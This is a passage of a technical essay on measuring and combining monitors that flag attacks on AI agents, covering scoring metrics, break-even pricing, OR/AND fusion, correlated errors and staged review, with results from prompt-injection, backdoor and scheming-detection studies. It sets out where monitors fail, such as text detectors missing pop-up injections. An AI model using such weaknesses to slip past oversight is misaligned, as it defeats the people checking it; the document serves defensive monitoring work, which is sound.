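This kind of score may be called an "asymmetric gain", but the term seems to have no settled definition, so anyone who reports one should give the formula and the weight. The right weight, λ, also depends on the base rate of attacks. If a catch is worth 225 false alarms, λ should be about 4.4 at a base rate of 0.1% and about 0.004 on a test set that is half attacks.

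Other scores have weights too, though they may be less obvious. The next table gives each score at a base rate of 0.1%. Its last column shows how many extra false alarms could come with each extra catch, starting from A, before the score fell.

| Score | Monitor A | Monitor B | Extra false alarms per extra catch at which the score stays level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.97% | 97.98% | 1 |
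| F1 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 16 |
| F2 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 20 |
| Net benefit, catch worth 225 false alarms | 66 | 71 | 225 |
| Youden's index | 0.69 | 0.78 | 999 |
| g-mean², simple form | 0.69 | 0.78 | about 1,240 for a gain of ten points |

Youden's index is recall minus FPR, so it is a weighted gain with λ = 1, which gives the two *rates* equal weight. When attacks are rare, one point of FPR contains far more cases than one point of recall. At a base rate of 0.1%, a catch is therefore worth 999 false alarms under the index, or about $20,000 if each false alarm costs $20. At 0.01%, the same catch is worth 9,999 false alarms, even though the attack is the same. Accuracy has the opposite problem because it gives equal weight to each *error*, so one more catch isn't worth even two more false alarms.

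In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), Van Calster, Collins and colleagues object to choosing a threshold by Youden's index because it implies that the best threshold probability equals the disease's prevalence. This follows from the break-even rule. If a catch is worth 999 false alarms, C ÷ (C + V) is 1 in 1,000, which is also the base rate.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals twice the number of catches divided by the sum of flags and attacks. On a balanced test set, F1 is 0.82 for A and 0.88 for B. At a base rate of 0.1%, it is 0.12 for A and 0.07 for B, although neither monitor has changed. Choosing the monitor with the higher F1 on a balanced benchmark can therefore mean choosing the one with the lower F1 on real traffic.

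F1 depends on the base rate, as it should, but the weight it gives to false alarms also depends on the monitor's own performance. A change raises F1 only if the share of attacks among the extra flags is more than half the current F1. For A at a base rate of 0.1%, that share is about 6%, or fewer than 16 false alarms per extra catch. For a monitor with an F1 of 0.82, it is 41%, or fewer than 1.5 false alarms per extra catch. The better the monitor already is, the fewer false alarms it can add per extra catch without lowering F1, even if a missed attack would do just as much harm.

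F-beta is a more general version in which a higher β gives more weight to recall:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × catches ÷ (flags + β² × attacks)

A still scores higher at the common choice of β = 2, and B scores higher only when β is above about 7.7. Anyone choosing a value that high would probably first have to work out what a catch is worth. Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures, and only F1 failed both of their main tests. A model that gives the correct probabilities doesn't reliably get the highest F1 on average, and F1 mixes statistical accuracy with usefulness without properly accounting for the consequences of errors.

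Measuring recall at a fixed FPR means treating false alarms as harmless up to a limit and unacceptable above it. Swets and colleagues consider this reasonable if someone can say which FPR is acceptable and that anything higher is intolerable. Van Calster and colleagues find no basis in decision theory for fixed limits of this kind, because the tolerable level of one error depends on the base rate and on how common the other error is. Both points seem right, but the organisation still needs another way to decide whether the limit should be 1% or 2%.

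### What g-mean² measures

OpenAI's g-mean² is meant for a different question, which is how easily a property of a model's behaviour can be detected by reading the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning). Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released code for computing it, and OpenAI says it will report the results for future frontier reasoning models. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the simplest form of g-mean², recall × (1 − FPR).

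A monitor that always flags or never flags has a g-mean² of zero, which is useful when comparing models. But g-mean² barely changes when an already low FPR falls further. If A's FPR fell from 1% to 0.1%, false alarms would drop from 999 a week to about 100, while g-mean² would only rise from 0.693 to 0.699. A monitor with 80% recall would score higher than A's current 0.693 even with an FPR of 13%, or about 13,000 false alarms a week.

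The formula is more complicated when researchers plant a cue that pushes the model towards a particular answer. They run each problem with and without the cue. As *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) sets it out, the score is then

adjusted recall × √(true-negative rate without the cue × true-negative rate with the cue)

Researchers have to adjust the recall because they can't tell whether the cue caused any particular answer. Suppose 80% of answers match the cue when it is present and 40% match when it is absent. The cue must then have caused at least half of the matching answers. If the monitor flags 40% of the matching answers, the adjusted recall is 40% divided by one half, or 80%.

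This is the most favourable reading, since it assumes every flag fell on an answer the cue caused. If the cue caused half the answers and all the flags fell on the other half, the true recall would be zero. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes this point in general terms. The adjusted recall is an upper bound, so a higher g-mean² doesn't establish that the monitor got better at catching answers the cue caused.

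In *Value Leakage* (2026), which tests whether models' own values influence their answers, true-negative rates were at or near 1 for every model, so differences in g-mean² came mostly from recall. False alarms lower the score when they are common. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compares nudges that researchers hid with ones they told the model to follow. In one setting, recall was 11 points higher for the open nudges, but g-mean² was only 0.01 higher. With open nudges, a model's reasoning often mentioned the instruction even when the model didn't act on it, and the monitor flagged those cases too.

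An operator should therefore not use g-mean² to choose between monitors when attacks are rare. OpenAI doesn't propose it for that purpose, but a reader of a system card could easily take it for a general measure of how well monitoring works.

### When nobody knows what a catch is worth

One objection to the break-even rule is that nobody knows V. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on breast irradiation, traces net benefit to an older formula by Peirce that assigns a profit to each true positive and a loss to each false positive. It notes that in most applications the profit and loss are unknown and impossible to measure. The same is probably true of attacks on agents.

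An organisation that refuses to estimate V, the value of a catch, still acts on some value of it. It accepts 14 false alarms per catch by running Monitor A, and it turns down eight more catches, at a rate of 125 extra false alarms per catch, by leaving A's threshold where it is. At $20 per false alarm, these choices make sense only if a catch is worth between about $285 and $2,500. If the security officer thinks that range is far too low, A's threshold is wrong whether or not the organisation buys Monitor B.

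Often the organisation only needs to calculate the break-even value and check whether all plausible values of V fall on the same side of it. If a second model reviews the flags and the average false alarm costs $0.50, B breaks even at $50 per catch. Few people would argue that catching an attack is worth less than that, so the organisation doesn't need to agree on a figure for V. If the average false alarm costs $20, B breaks even at $2,000 per catch, which is well within the plausible range, so the organisation has to estimate V more carefully or make false alarms cheaper.

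Van Calster and colleagues give a medical example in which people could agree on a decision despite having different values. A model called ADNEX estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons decide how extensively to operate. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds for extensive surgery from 5% to 40%. At 5%, they would accept 19 unnecessary extensive operations to treat one more cancer, and at 40% they would accept only 1.5. In a study of 894 women, using the model had a higher net benefit at every threshold in that range than operating extensively on everyone or on no one, so the clinicians could agree to use it without agreeing on a threshold.

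If estimating two prices seems too difficult, Swets and colleagues suggest estimating only their ratio. For a monitor, the organisation could ask its reviewers and security staff how many false alarms they would accept to catch one more attack. Their answers will differ, but if they are all above 100 or all below it, the choice between A and B is clear.

Rare disasters make V harder to estimate. Suppose that, besides the one attack in ten that costs $50,000, one attack in 10,000 would cost $50 million. At 100 attacks a week, such an attack would happen about once every two years, so the organisation may well have no record of one. The possibility would still double the expected harm per attack from $5,000 to $10,000. If a person reads every flag, the value of a catch would rise from $800 to $1,600, and B would become the better choice. An organisation that estimates V only from its own incidents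 is therefore likely to set it too low, unless those incidents include such a disaster.

### When to use a flag budget instead

The break-even rule assumes that every false alarm costs the same. This stops being true once reviewers have more flags than they can read.

In that situation, a flag budget is better than a price. The organisation should set each monitor to produce as many flags as the reviewers can read, say 1,200 a week, and choose the one that prevents more harm. It doesn't need to know C, because both monitors take up the same amount of reviewers' time. If attacks are about equally harmful, it doesn't need V either and can just count catches.

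This works if the organisation can't add reviewers soon and a flag only takes up their time. It doesn't suit a monitor that blocks actions, because each false alarm then disrupts somebody's work, however few there are. Prices are more useful there, perhaps with a limit on blocks based on how many users will tolerate before they switch the monitor off.

Over a longer period, the organisation can change its review budget by comparing what an extra catch costs with what it is worth. Reading all of B's flags instead of all of A's would mean reading 1,009 more a week, which takes about 101 hours and costs about $9,100 at $9 a flag. The organisation would get ten more catches a week, at about $910 each. It should keep the team as it is if a catch is worth $800, but hire more reviewers if a catch is worth $1,600, unless it can find a cheaper way to remove false alarms.

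## Why combined detectors tend to trade recall for false alarms

The organisation could keep Monitor A and add a second detector instead of replacing it. Suppose a vendor offers Detector C, with a recall of 50% and an FPR of 5%. C is worse than A on both measures, but it may catch some of the 30 attacks a week that A misses. Whether C is worth adding depends on how the organisation combines the two and on how often they make the same mistakes.

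### Ways to combine detectors

The OR rule flags a session if either detector fires, and the AND rule flags it only if both do. Under the OR rule, a new detector, even one that fires at random, can add flags but never remove any, so neither recall nor FPR can fall. A vendor who reports that its product raised a monitor's recall from 70% to 76% therefore hasn't yet shown that the product detects anything. A lower FPR under the AND rule doesn't show this either, since adding a detector under that rule can only remove flags. With three or more detectors, a majority vote is a compromise between the two rules.

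These rules ignore how confident each detector is, while averaging the scores takes confidence into account. If two detectors with thresholds of 0.7 both give a session 0.65, the OR rule doesn't flag it, but averaging with a threshold of 0.6 does. Averaging with that threshold would not flag a session that one detector scores at 0.75 and the other at 0.1, although the OR rule would. Averaging only makes sense if the scores are on similar scales. Taking the highest score instead of the average is the same as an OR rule with one shared threshold.

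Learned fusion trains a small model, such as a logistic regression, to classify labelled cases from the detectors' scores. It can learn, for example, that C's flags are informative only when A's score is already somewhat high. But it needs labelled attacks, and it may learn the peculiarities of those attacks instead of patterns that hold for others.

### What a second detector adds under the OR rule

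A's flags stand whatever C does, so only the sessions that A left unflagged matter. Let r be the share of A's missed attacks that C flags, and f the share of the unflagged benign sessions that C flags. Then

gain in recall = (1 − TPR₁) × r

rise in FPR = (1 − FPR₁) × f

trade ratio = [(1 − TPR₁) ÷ (1 − FPR₁)] × (r ÷ f)

where TPR₁ and FPR₁ are A's recall and FPR. The last factor, r ÷ f, is C's likelihood ratio among the leftovers. It tells us how many times likelier C is to flag an attack that A missed than a benign session that A passed.

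Any second detector has to do better than random flagging. If the organisation flagged leftovers at random, r and f would be equal and the likelihood ratio would be 1. Monitor A's trade ratio would be 0.30 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.3 points of recall per point of FPR.

The result for Detector C depends on how much its misses overlap with A's. The table assumes in both columns that C's false alarms are independent of A's.

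| | C catches 50% of A's misses (independent errors) | C catches 20% of A's misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recall gained | 15 points | 6 points |
| FPR added | 4.95 points | 4.95 points |
| Likelihood ratio among the leftovers | 10 | 4 |
| Trade ratio | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Extra false alarms per extra catch, at a 0.1% base rate | 330 | 824 |

C beats random flagging in both columns, since the same number of random flags would catch only 1.5 extra attacks a week, but that may not be enough to justify adding it. At $20 per false alarm, each extra catch in the right-hand column costs about $16,500. The organisation could instead lower A's threshold, which is cheaper and catches 80% of attacks at an FPR of 2.5%, compared with 76% at almost 6% for A and C together in the right-hand column.

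### Why gains and costs are often of similar size

The formula suggests why a second detector so often adds about as many points of FPR as of recall. One reason is that the first detector leaves little recall to gain. The factor (1 − TPR₁) ÷ (1 − FPR₁) is below 1 whenever the first detector is better than chance, and it shrinks as that detector improves. If the second detector has a likelihood ratio of 10 on the cases the first doesn't flag, it adds three points of recall per point of FPR when the first has a recall of 70%, but only one when the first has a recall of 90%.

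The attacks that A misses are probably better disguised than average, so C will catch a smaller share of them than of attacks in general. False alarms may not overlap in the same way, because the two detectors can react to different kinds of harmless but unusual behavior. In that case, r falls while f stays the same.

Threshold tuning probably contributes too. People who maximise Youden's index, or aim for high accuracy or F1 on a test set that is half attacks, choose a threshold where the slope of the ROC curve is near 1. The last cases the detector flags therefore add roughly one point of recall per point of FPR. The first detector has often caught the obvious attacks already, so much of what the second adds comes from these borderline cases.

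This argument is a derivation, and its claims about hard attacks and borderline cases are guesses about how detectors behave. It predicts trade ratios around 1, which at a base rate of 0.1% means about a thousand extra false alarms for each extra attack caught.

### Text rules added to two language models

In *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gosmar and Dahl (2026) tested combinations of detectors on 1,000 synthetic messages between travel-planning agents. Half of the messages are attacks, defined broadly to include prompt injection, data exfiltration, tool abuse, identity attacks and hallucination, so some of the "attacks" are just factual errors.

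The experiment used three detectors: a set of four text-matching rules, a detector for suspicious behaviour such as bursts of messages or repeated probing, and a small language model that scores the risk of each message. The rules alone caught 130 attacks and wrongly flagged 50 benign messages. The next table gives catches and false alarms for each way of combining the detectors, with each of two language models.

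| Rule | Qwen3 8B: catches | Qwen3 8B: false alarms | Gemma 4 12B: catches | Gemma 4 12B: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 217 | 11 | 419 | 57 |
| OR of all three detectors | 276 | 58 | 419 | 84 |
| AND of text rules and language model | 99 | 3 | 130 | 23 |
| Majority of the three detectors | 99 | 3 | 158 | 23 |
| Two precise text rules flag alone, language model decides the rest | 232 | 23 | 419 | 57 |

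With Qwen3, the OR rule raised recall from 43.4% to 55.2% and FPR from 2.2% to 11.6%. On a test set that is half attacks, it added 59 catches and 47 false alarms. If only 0.1% of messages were attacks, the same rates would give about 796 extra false alarms per extra catch. The added detectors still did better than random flagging. They flagged 20.8% of the attacks that Qwen3 had missed and 9.6% of the benign messages it had passed, a likelihood ratio of 2.2. Randomly flagging 9.6% of all the messages Qwen3 had passed would have caught about 27 more attacks instead of 59.

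Combining the text rules with Gemma under an OR rule added 27 false alarms and caught no additional attacks. The text rules match only easy attacks, and Gemma had already caught all 180 of those. Randomly flagging the cases Gemma had not flagged, at the rate the rules flagged the benign ones, would have caught about five attacks, so the rules did worse than random on this test set. Adding a text check to Raghav's probe for leaking calls also produced no detectable gain.

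The test set was hard for the rules. Gosmar and Dahl deliberately wrote benign messages containing the phrases the rules look for, and their difficulty levels largely correspond to whether an attack contains such phrases. The rules would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic than they did on this test set.

The AND rule removed most of the false alarms and most of the catches. The baseline for comparison is discarding flags at random, which cuts recall and FPR by the same proportion. With Gemma, the AND rule did worse than this baseline, keeping 31% of the catches and 40% of the false alarms. Discarding flags at random until 23 false alarms were left would have kept about 169 catches instead of 130. With Qwen3, the AND rule did better than the baseline, keeping 46% of the catches and 27% of the false alarms, but the 27% is very uncertain because only three false alarms remained.

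In the last row of the table, two rules that looked precise could flag a message without the language model, which decided everything else. With Gemma, this gave the same result as the model alone, without calling it on 89 of the 1,000 messages. With Qwen3, it added 15 catches and 12 false alarms, almost the same ratio as the OR rule's 59 and 47.

Lowering Qwen3's own thresholds produced the fewest extra false alarms per extra catch. Gosmar and Dahl chose a new threshold on half of the messages and tested it on the other half, which contains 267 attacks and 244 benign messages. Lowering all of Qwen3's thresholds by 40% raised its catches from 106 to 184 and its false alarms from 4 to 10. At a base rate of 0.1%, this is about 84 extra false alarms per extra catch, roughly a tenth of the OR rule's figure. This estimate rests on only six extra false alarms, so it could easily be off by a factor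 of two, but the gap between it and the OR rule's figure is much larger than that.

Tuning Gemma's threshold in the same way raised its recall by 4.5 points and its FPR by 4.1 points. The threshold was chosen to maximize F1 on a nearly balanced set, so the derivation predicts a trade ratio close to 1.

The order in which an operator adds detectors also affects how good the trade looks. In a separate test on 50 hostile and 50 benign conversations, the text rules caught 23 hostile conversations with no false alarms. The behavioural check caught 40 but also flagged 25 benign ones. Combined under the OR rule, they caught all 50 and flagged 25 benign ones. Adding the rules to the behavioural check therefore brought ten more catches and no more false alarms, while adding the behavioural check to the rules brought 27 more catches and 25 more false alarms. The rules are the better starting point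 if false alarms are a serious problem. However, the rules could have a true FPR of up to about 6% and still plausibly raise no false alarms in 50 conversations, so adding them may bring some false alarms in practice.

### Overlapping catches and separate false alarms

*WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark of prompt-injection detectors for web agents, includes a larger test of the OR rule. It combined five text detectors and, separately, five image detectors. The strongest text detector was PromptArmor, which uses GPT-4o to check whether a passage contains a malicious instruction. The strongest image detector was GPT-4o with a similar prompt. The table shows the effect of adding the other four detectors to the strongest one in each group, alongside the results from Gosmar and Dahl. The last three columns are calculated from the published rates.

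| Starting point and addition | Recall gained (points) | FPR added (points) | Trade ratio | Likelihood ratio among the leftovers | Extra false alarms per extra catch at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, plus text rules and behavioural check | 11.8 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 796 |
| Gemma, plus text rules and behavioural check | 0 | 5.4 | 0 | 0 | no extra catches |
| Text rules, plus behavioural check (conversations) | 54.0 | 50.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 925 |
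| PromptArmor, plus four text detectors | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 507 |
| GPT-4o on images, plus four image detectors | 11.6 | 13.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1,170 |

Four of the five trade ratios are between 0.9 and 2, which fits the derivation fairly well. The evidence is limited because the five comparisons come from only two studies, and four of the five additions combine several detectors of very different quality. For example, the JailGuard image detector caught 6.8% of malicious images and flagged 4.5% of benign ones, so it was likely to add false alarms but few extra catches.

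The text results also suggest that misses overlap more than false alarms do. The five detectors' average FPRs add up to 1.71%, and the OR rule's average FPR was 1.70%, so they almost never flagged the same innocent passage. Their average recalls add up to 55%, but together they caught only 31%. These rates are per passage, and false alarms accumulate over a web page as they do over the steps of a session.

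Most of the overlap in missed attacks seems to come from kinds of attack that defeat every text detector. On one set of malicious emails and messages, PromptArmor caught 55% and another detector, DataSentinel, caught 39%. The OR rule caught 71%, close to the 72% expected if errors were independent. But on malicious text in pop-ups, no detector caught even 1%, and the OR rule caught only 1.4%. Adding a fifth or sixth similar text detector would probably not help there. GPT-4o caught 75% of the pop-up attacks when it was given screenshots, which the text detectors did not have, and its FPR on benign screenshots was 0.3%.

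Some of the extra false alarms come from running each detector separately. *CAITLYN* (2026), in which LLM agents write their own detectors for new injection attacks, compared running the detectors separately with merging them into two model calls, either of which could raise an alarm. Merging cut the false positive rate from 6.8% to 3.2%, while recall was either higher or at most 2.2 points lower. Presumably, a model that considers several suspicions together can dismiss some that would have raised an alarm on their own.

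### Correlated errors and the limits of averaging

Averaging reduces random error, but only the part that the detectors don't share. If k detectors are about equally good and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is worth about

k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

independent detectors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between the errors of nine LLM judges was 0.391, so the panel was worth 2.18 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were worth about 3.5. Neither panel was looking for attacks, but the monitor designs that rely on several LLM judges are similar enough that the same problem probably affects them.

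An obvious response is to choose detectors that disagree. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, tested this by using 24 open-weight language models to monitor code for backdoors, meaning deliberate flaws in programs that pass their visible tests. The main test set had 172 programs with backdoors and 1,203 without. Jha measured each monitor by the area under its ROC curve up to an FPR of 10%, rescaled so that a perfect monitor scores 1 and a random one scores 0.05.

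The agreement between two monitors' scores on attacks had almost no correlation with how much their average improved on the better monitor (a rank correlation of +0.05). Jha explains this by splitting agreement into two parts. Monitors agree partly because they recognise the same obvious backdoors and partly because they make the same mistakes. One part predicted a larger gain and the other a smaller one, so they cancelled out in the total. Weak monitors often disagreed because they made different mistakes, which is not the kind of diversity an operator wants.

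When Jha matched monitors on skill, panels that mixed model families did no better than panels from a single family. A panel's gain over its best member shrank as the panel's average skill rose, with a rank correlation of −0.66 for pairs and −0.70 for groups of three. No method of selecting panels by their correlations beat the best single monitor on new data.

Panels can still be worthwhile. Jha describes earlier work by Koran and others in which most of the diverse panels of cheap monitors beat one call to a stronger model that cost about as much as the whole panel. Jha instead compared each panel with its own best member, which is the relevant comparison for an operator who already runs a strong monitor. All 24 of his monitors also read the same code and answered the same question, so his results provide little evidence about adding a detector that uses different evidence, such as a screenshot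 or the model's activations. The detector in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that gained recall at the same false-alarm budget used activations as well as behaviour.

### Gains at a fixed false-positive rate

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, combined a guard model with an out-of-distribution detector. The guard model, a classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe conversations, flags conversations that look unsafe. The out-of-distribution detector flags conversations that look unlike anything in the training data. They trained both on a deliberately narrow set of conversations and tested them on seven kinds of failure missing from that set, including jailbreaks, deception about tool use, extreme sycophancy and scheming.

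They used two main out-of-distribution detectors. One measures perplexity, or how surprising a language model finds the words. The other measures Mahalanobis distance, or how far the guard model's activations are from those it usually has on safe conversations. Typical distances range from 50 to 100, while the guard model's scores are much smaller, so a plain average would mostly have followed the distance. Feng and colleagues used a weighted sum instead:

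combined score = guard score + λ × out-of-distribution score

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, then set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Monitor (Gemma 2 9B) | Average recall on unfamiliar failures | FPR on familiar safe conversations | FPR on safe conversations in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 1% | 0.0% |
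| Five guard models, highest score | 37.1% | 1% | 0.0% |
| Guard model + perplexity | 43.1% | 1% | 10.9% |
| Guard model + Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 1% | 98.4% |
| Guard model + both | 45.7% | 1% | 97.8% |

Adding perplexity raised recall by 4.3 points with no extra false alarms on familiar conversations. The five guard models together did slightly worse than one alone, and Feng and colleagues found that their outputs were highly correlated. Most of the gain from the out-of-distribution detectors came on jailbreaks, scheming and sycophancy. No combination caught even 2% of the insecure code.

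The Swahili column shows a serious limitation of the monitor with Mahalanobis distance. Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili to test how the monitors treat harmless but unfamiliar text, and this monitor flagged nearly all of them. If only 1% of an organisation's benign traffic were this unfamiliar, the monitor's FPR would rise from 1% to almost 2%, as high as Monitor B's. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut its Swahili FPR to 7.6% and left average recall at 44.8%. An operator can therefore fix such problems, but only after going through the false alarms to find them.

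*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) shows how much the weighting of weak signals can matter. The study simulates a large company's computer systems, based on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. The attacks come from compromised laptops, insiders and misused services, and the study doesn't monitor LLM agents. Many detectors report signals about a person, device or service, and a fusion step keeps a running estimate of the risk from each one.

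One fusion method is noisy-OR, a gradual version of the OR rule. Each new signal of weight w changes the risk from r to

1 − (1 − r) × (1 − w)

so many small signals can add up to an alarm. Canale compared two ways of setting w from the signal's score s and the number of times a day that its rule fires, f. The milder version divides s by 1 + log(1 + f), and the stronger one divides it by 1 + f ÷ 10.

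Suppose a rule with a score of 0.8 fires 300 times a day. If the logarithm is natural, the milder version gives each signal a weight of 0.12, and ten signals raise the risk to 0.72, just above the study's alarm threshold of 0.7. The stronger version reduces the weight to 0.026, so ten signals raise the risk to only 0.23.

Both versions caught 62% of the attacks. The milder one raised 290 false alarms a day and the stronger one 30. Within a limit of ten false alarms a day, the difference shows up as recall:

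| How the signals are combined | Recall within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | 2% |
| Noisy-OR, milder weighting | 10% |
| Noisy-OR, stronger weighting | 49% |

A model trained on labelled simulations added another 14 points. Passing some of the risk between linked people, devices and services raised recall from 62% to 81% within the same limit on attacks that left traces in several systems, but added only three points on other attacks. The simulation favours all of these methods because every system keeps complete logs and the identities always match. On real login records from a single source, Canale's methods found almost nothing within the limit.

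In both studies, the better combinations reset the threshold after combining the scores, so they could drop some old flags as well as add new ones, whereas the OR rule can only add flags.

### The best possible combination

The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the combination with the highest recall at any given FPR. For each pattern of evidence, the operator computes a likelihood ratio, which is the pattern's probability among attacks divided by its probability among benign cases, and flags the patterns with the highest ratios first. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) shows that, for agents that use tools, a threshold on this ratio blocks the fewest compliant actions of any rule that misses no more than a given share of violations.

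Barreno, Cardenas and Tygar (2007), in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, apply the lemma to detectors that answer only yes or no. Two detectors can produce four patterns. For Monitor A and Detector C, with C catching 20% of A's misses, a week looks like this:

| Detectors that fired | Attacks | Benign sessions | Likelihood ratio | Benign sessions per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
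| Both | 44 | 50 | 880 | 1.1 |
| A only | 26 | 949 | 27 | 37 |
| C only | 6 | 4,945 | 1.2 | 824 |
| Neither | 24 | 93,956 | 0.26 | 3,915 |

The best rule flags the table's rows in order, stopping when the next row is no longer worth flagging. As the value of a catch rises, the best rule changes from AND to A alone, and then to OR once a catch is worth more than 824 false alarms. C is a poor addition under OR, but it is quite informative about sessions that A has already flagged. If a catch is worth only ten false alarms, running A alone does more harm than good, while the AND rule catches 44 attacks for 50 false alarms, a net benefit of 39 catches a week.

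Barreno and colleagues prove that when the detectors' errors are independent, the AND and OR rules are both on the best possible ROC curve, and both do better than choosing between the detectors at random. They also show that this can fail when the errors are related. In one example, the first detector has a recall of 70% and an FPR of 20%, and the second has a recall of 42.5% and an FPR of 40%, which is slightly better than chance. Among the cases the first doesn't flag, however, the second flags a third of the attacks and 37.5% of the benign cases, so adding it with the OR rule is worse than flagging some of those cases at random.

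The method needs estimates of how often each pattern occurs, and the number of patterns doubles with every added detector. Ten detectors produce 1,024 patterns, most of which will hardly ever appear in a test set. When detectors are independent within each class, the likelihood ratio of a pattern is the product of the detectors' separate ratios, so the operator can add up the logarithms of those ratios. A weighted sum of scores, like the one Feng and colleagues used, can approximate this if the scores behave roughly like log-likelihood ratios. If the detectors' errors are correlated, the sum counts the same evidence twice and overstates its strength.

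Doctors who combine two tests face the same choice. In *Assessing the gain in diagnostic performance when combining two diagnostic tests*, Macaskill, Walter and colleagues (2002) compare the combined test with one of its components by their likelihood ratios, using Pap and HPV tests as an example. The likelihood ratio for a positive result is recall ÷ FPR, which should be high, and the ratio for a negative result is (1 − recall) ÷ (1 − FPR), which should be low. If neither test is better on both ratios, they decide by the expected numbers of additional true and false positives.

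Under the OR rule, adding a second detector improves the negative likelihood ratio exactly when that detector beats random flagging. It improves the positive likelihood ratio only if the new flags are more reliable than the old ones, which is rare. Gemma alone is better than Gemma with the added detectors on both the positive ratio (7.4 against 5.0) and the negative ratio (0.18 against 0.19). For Qwen3, adding the detectors improves the negative ratio from 0.58 to 0.51 but worsens the positive ratio from 20 to 4.8. Deciding whether to add them to Qwen3 therefore requires counting catches and false alarms and deciding how much weight to give each.

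Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, gives a small example with dollar costs. GPT-2, an old, very small language model, drafts replies that sometimes address the wrong person. One detector reads a feature of the model's activations, and the other is a hand-written rule that fails 5% of the time. A missed error costs $50 and a false alarm $0.42. The activation detector alone was cheapest for error rates from 0.5% to 10%, and the OR rule became cheapest at 20%. This is because the break-even ratio falls from about 0.4 at an error rate of 2% to about 0.03 at 20%, so a much smaller gain in recall justifies the same rise in false alarms. Munigety also concludes that the AND rule becomes the best choice when misses become much more expensive relative to false alarms. This seems to be the wrong way round, since the AND rule misses more errors than the OR rule.

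### Testing whether a second detector adds information

An operator can find out whether a new detector adds information or only flags with labelled cases that neither detector has seen before:

1. Set aside every case that the current monitor flags. Among the rest, divide the share of attacks that the new detector flags by the share of benign cases that it flags. If the result is 1 or less, the detector adds nothing useful under the OR rule.
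2. Lower the current monitor's threshold until it raises as many flags as the OR combination, and compare recall. Qwen3 would fail here, because its own lower threshold caught more attacks than the added detectors did, with fewer false alarms.
3. Combine the two scores in a weighted sum or a small learned model, fitted on other data, and set its threshold to give the same number of flags again. If recall is still no higher than with the current monitor alone, the new detector probably has nothing to add on this kind of traffic. The third step is needed because a detector can fail the first two and still help to sort the existing flags, as C does for A.

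The first step may need more attacks than people expect. If a test set has 100 attacks and Monitor A catches 70, only 30 are left to test C on. Suppose C flags six of them, or 20%. A standard 95% interval runs from about 8% to 39%. At a base rate of 0.1%, that means roughly 430 to 2,100 extra false alarms per extra catch. If C flagged none of the 30, the true share could still be as high as 10%, twice its FPR. Past attacks that A is known to have missed are therefore especially useful for testing C, provided nobody has used them to train it.

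## Using a second review to remove false alarms

Detector C was a poor addition to Monitor A under an OR rule, but it was informative about sessions that A had already flagged. Staged review uses a second detector only on cases that the first has flagged. The first detector is sensitive and cheap to run, and it reads every case. The second is more expensive, but it doesn't have to read most of the traffic. As under an AND rule, a case stays flagged only if both detectors flag it.

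The second stage can only remove flags, so the first stage should raise far more than a person would tolerate receiving directly.

### How the rates multiply

Recall and FPR each multiply through the stages:

recall = first-stage recall × share of flagged attacks that the second stage keeps

FPR = first-stage FPR × share of false flags that the second stage keeps

Suppose our organisation runs a first stage with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 5%, followed by a reviewer that keeps 95% of the true flags and 4% of the false ones. Overall recall is then 85.5% and overall FPR is 0.2%.

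| | Attacks, of 100 | Benign sessions, of 99,900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first stage | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Still flagged after the second stage | about 86 | about 200 | 30% |

The staged system catches more attacks than Monitor B and raises a fifth as many false alarms as Monitor A, but it needs 5,085 second reviews a week. At $0.05 each, these cost about $254 a week. If people did them, at six minutes each, the reviews would take more than 500 hours a week.

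The second stage's rates must be measured on cases the first stage has already flagged. Suppose a vendor tests the reviewer on random benign sessions and finds an FPR of 0.5%. Multiplying this by 5% would predict 25 false alarms a week instead of 200. The prediction is too low because the second stage is usually more likely to flag a benign session if the first stage flagged it too.

The second stage cannot recover an attack that the first stage misses, so even a perfect reviewer would catch only 90 of the 100 attacks here.

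### What a first-stage flag costs

As in the earlier pricing example, a second model reduces the average cost of a false flag, here from $9 to $0.41, because only 4% of false flags reach a person. The second model also dismisses one in twenty true flags, so a true flag is worth slightly less on average than before.

With a catch worth $800 and a base rate of 0.1%, the break-even ratio falls from about 11 to about 0.5, so the organisation can lower the first stage's threshold much further. Doing so will change the second stage's rates, because the additional attacks flagged are probably less obvious and easier to dismiss by mistake. The organisation should measure those rates again at the new threshold.

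The same reasoning can lead an operator to drop the first stage and have the second model review every session. Reviewing the other 94,915 sessions, which contain ten attacks, would cost about $4,750 a week. Ignoring any extra false alarms, this pays if the model catches at least six of those attacks when each catch is worth $800, or at least two when each is worth $4,500. If a second review cost $0.50 instead of $0.05, it would not pay at either value.

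### The two stages in Claude Code

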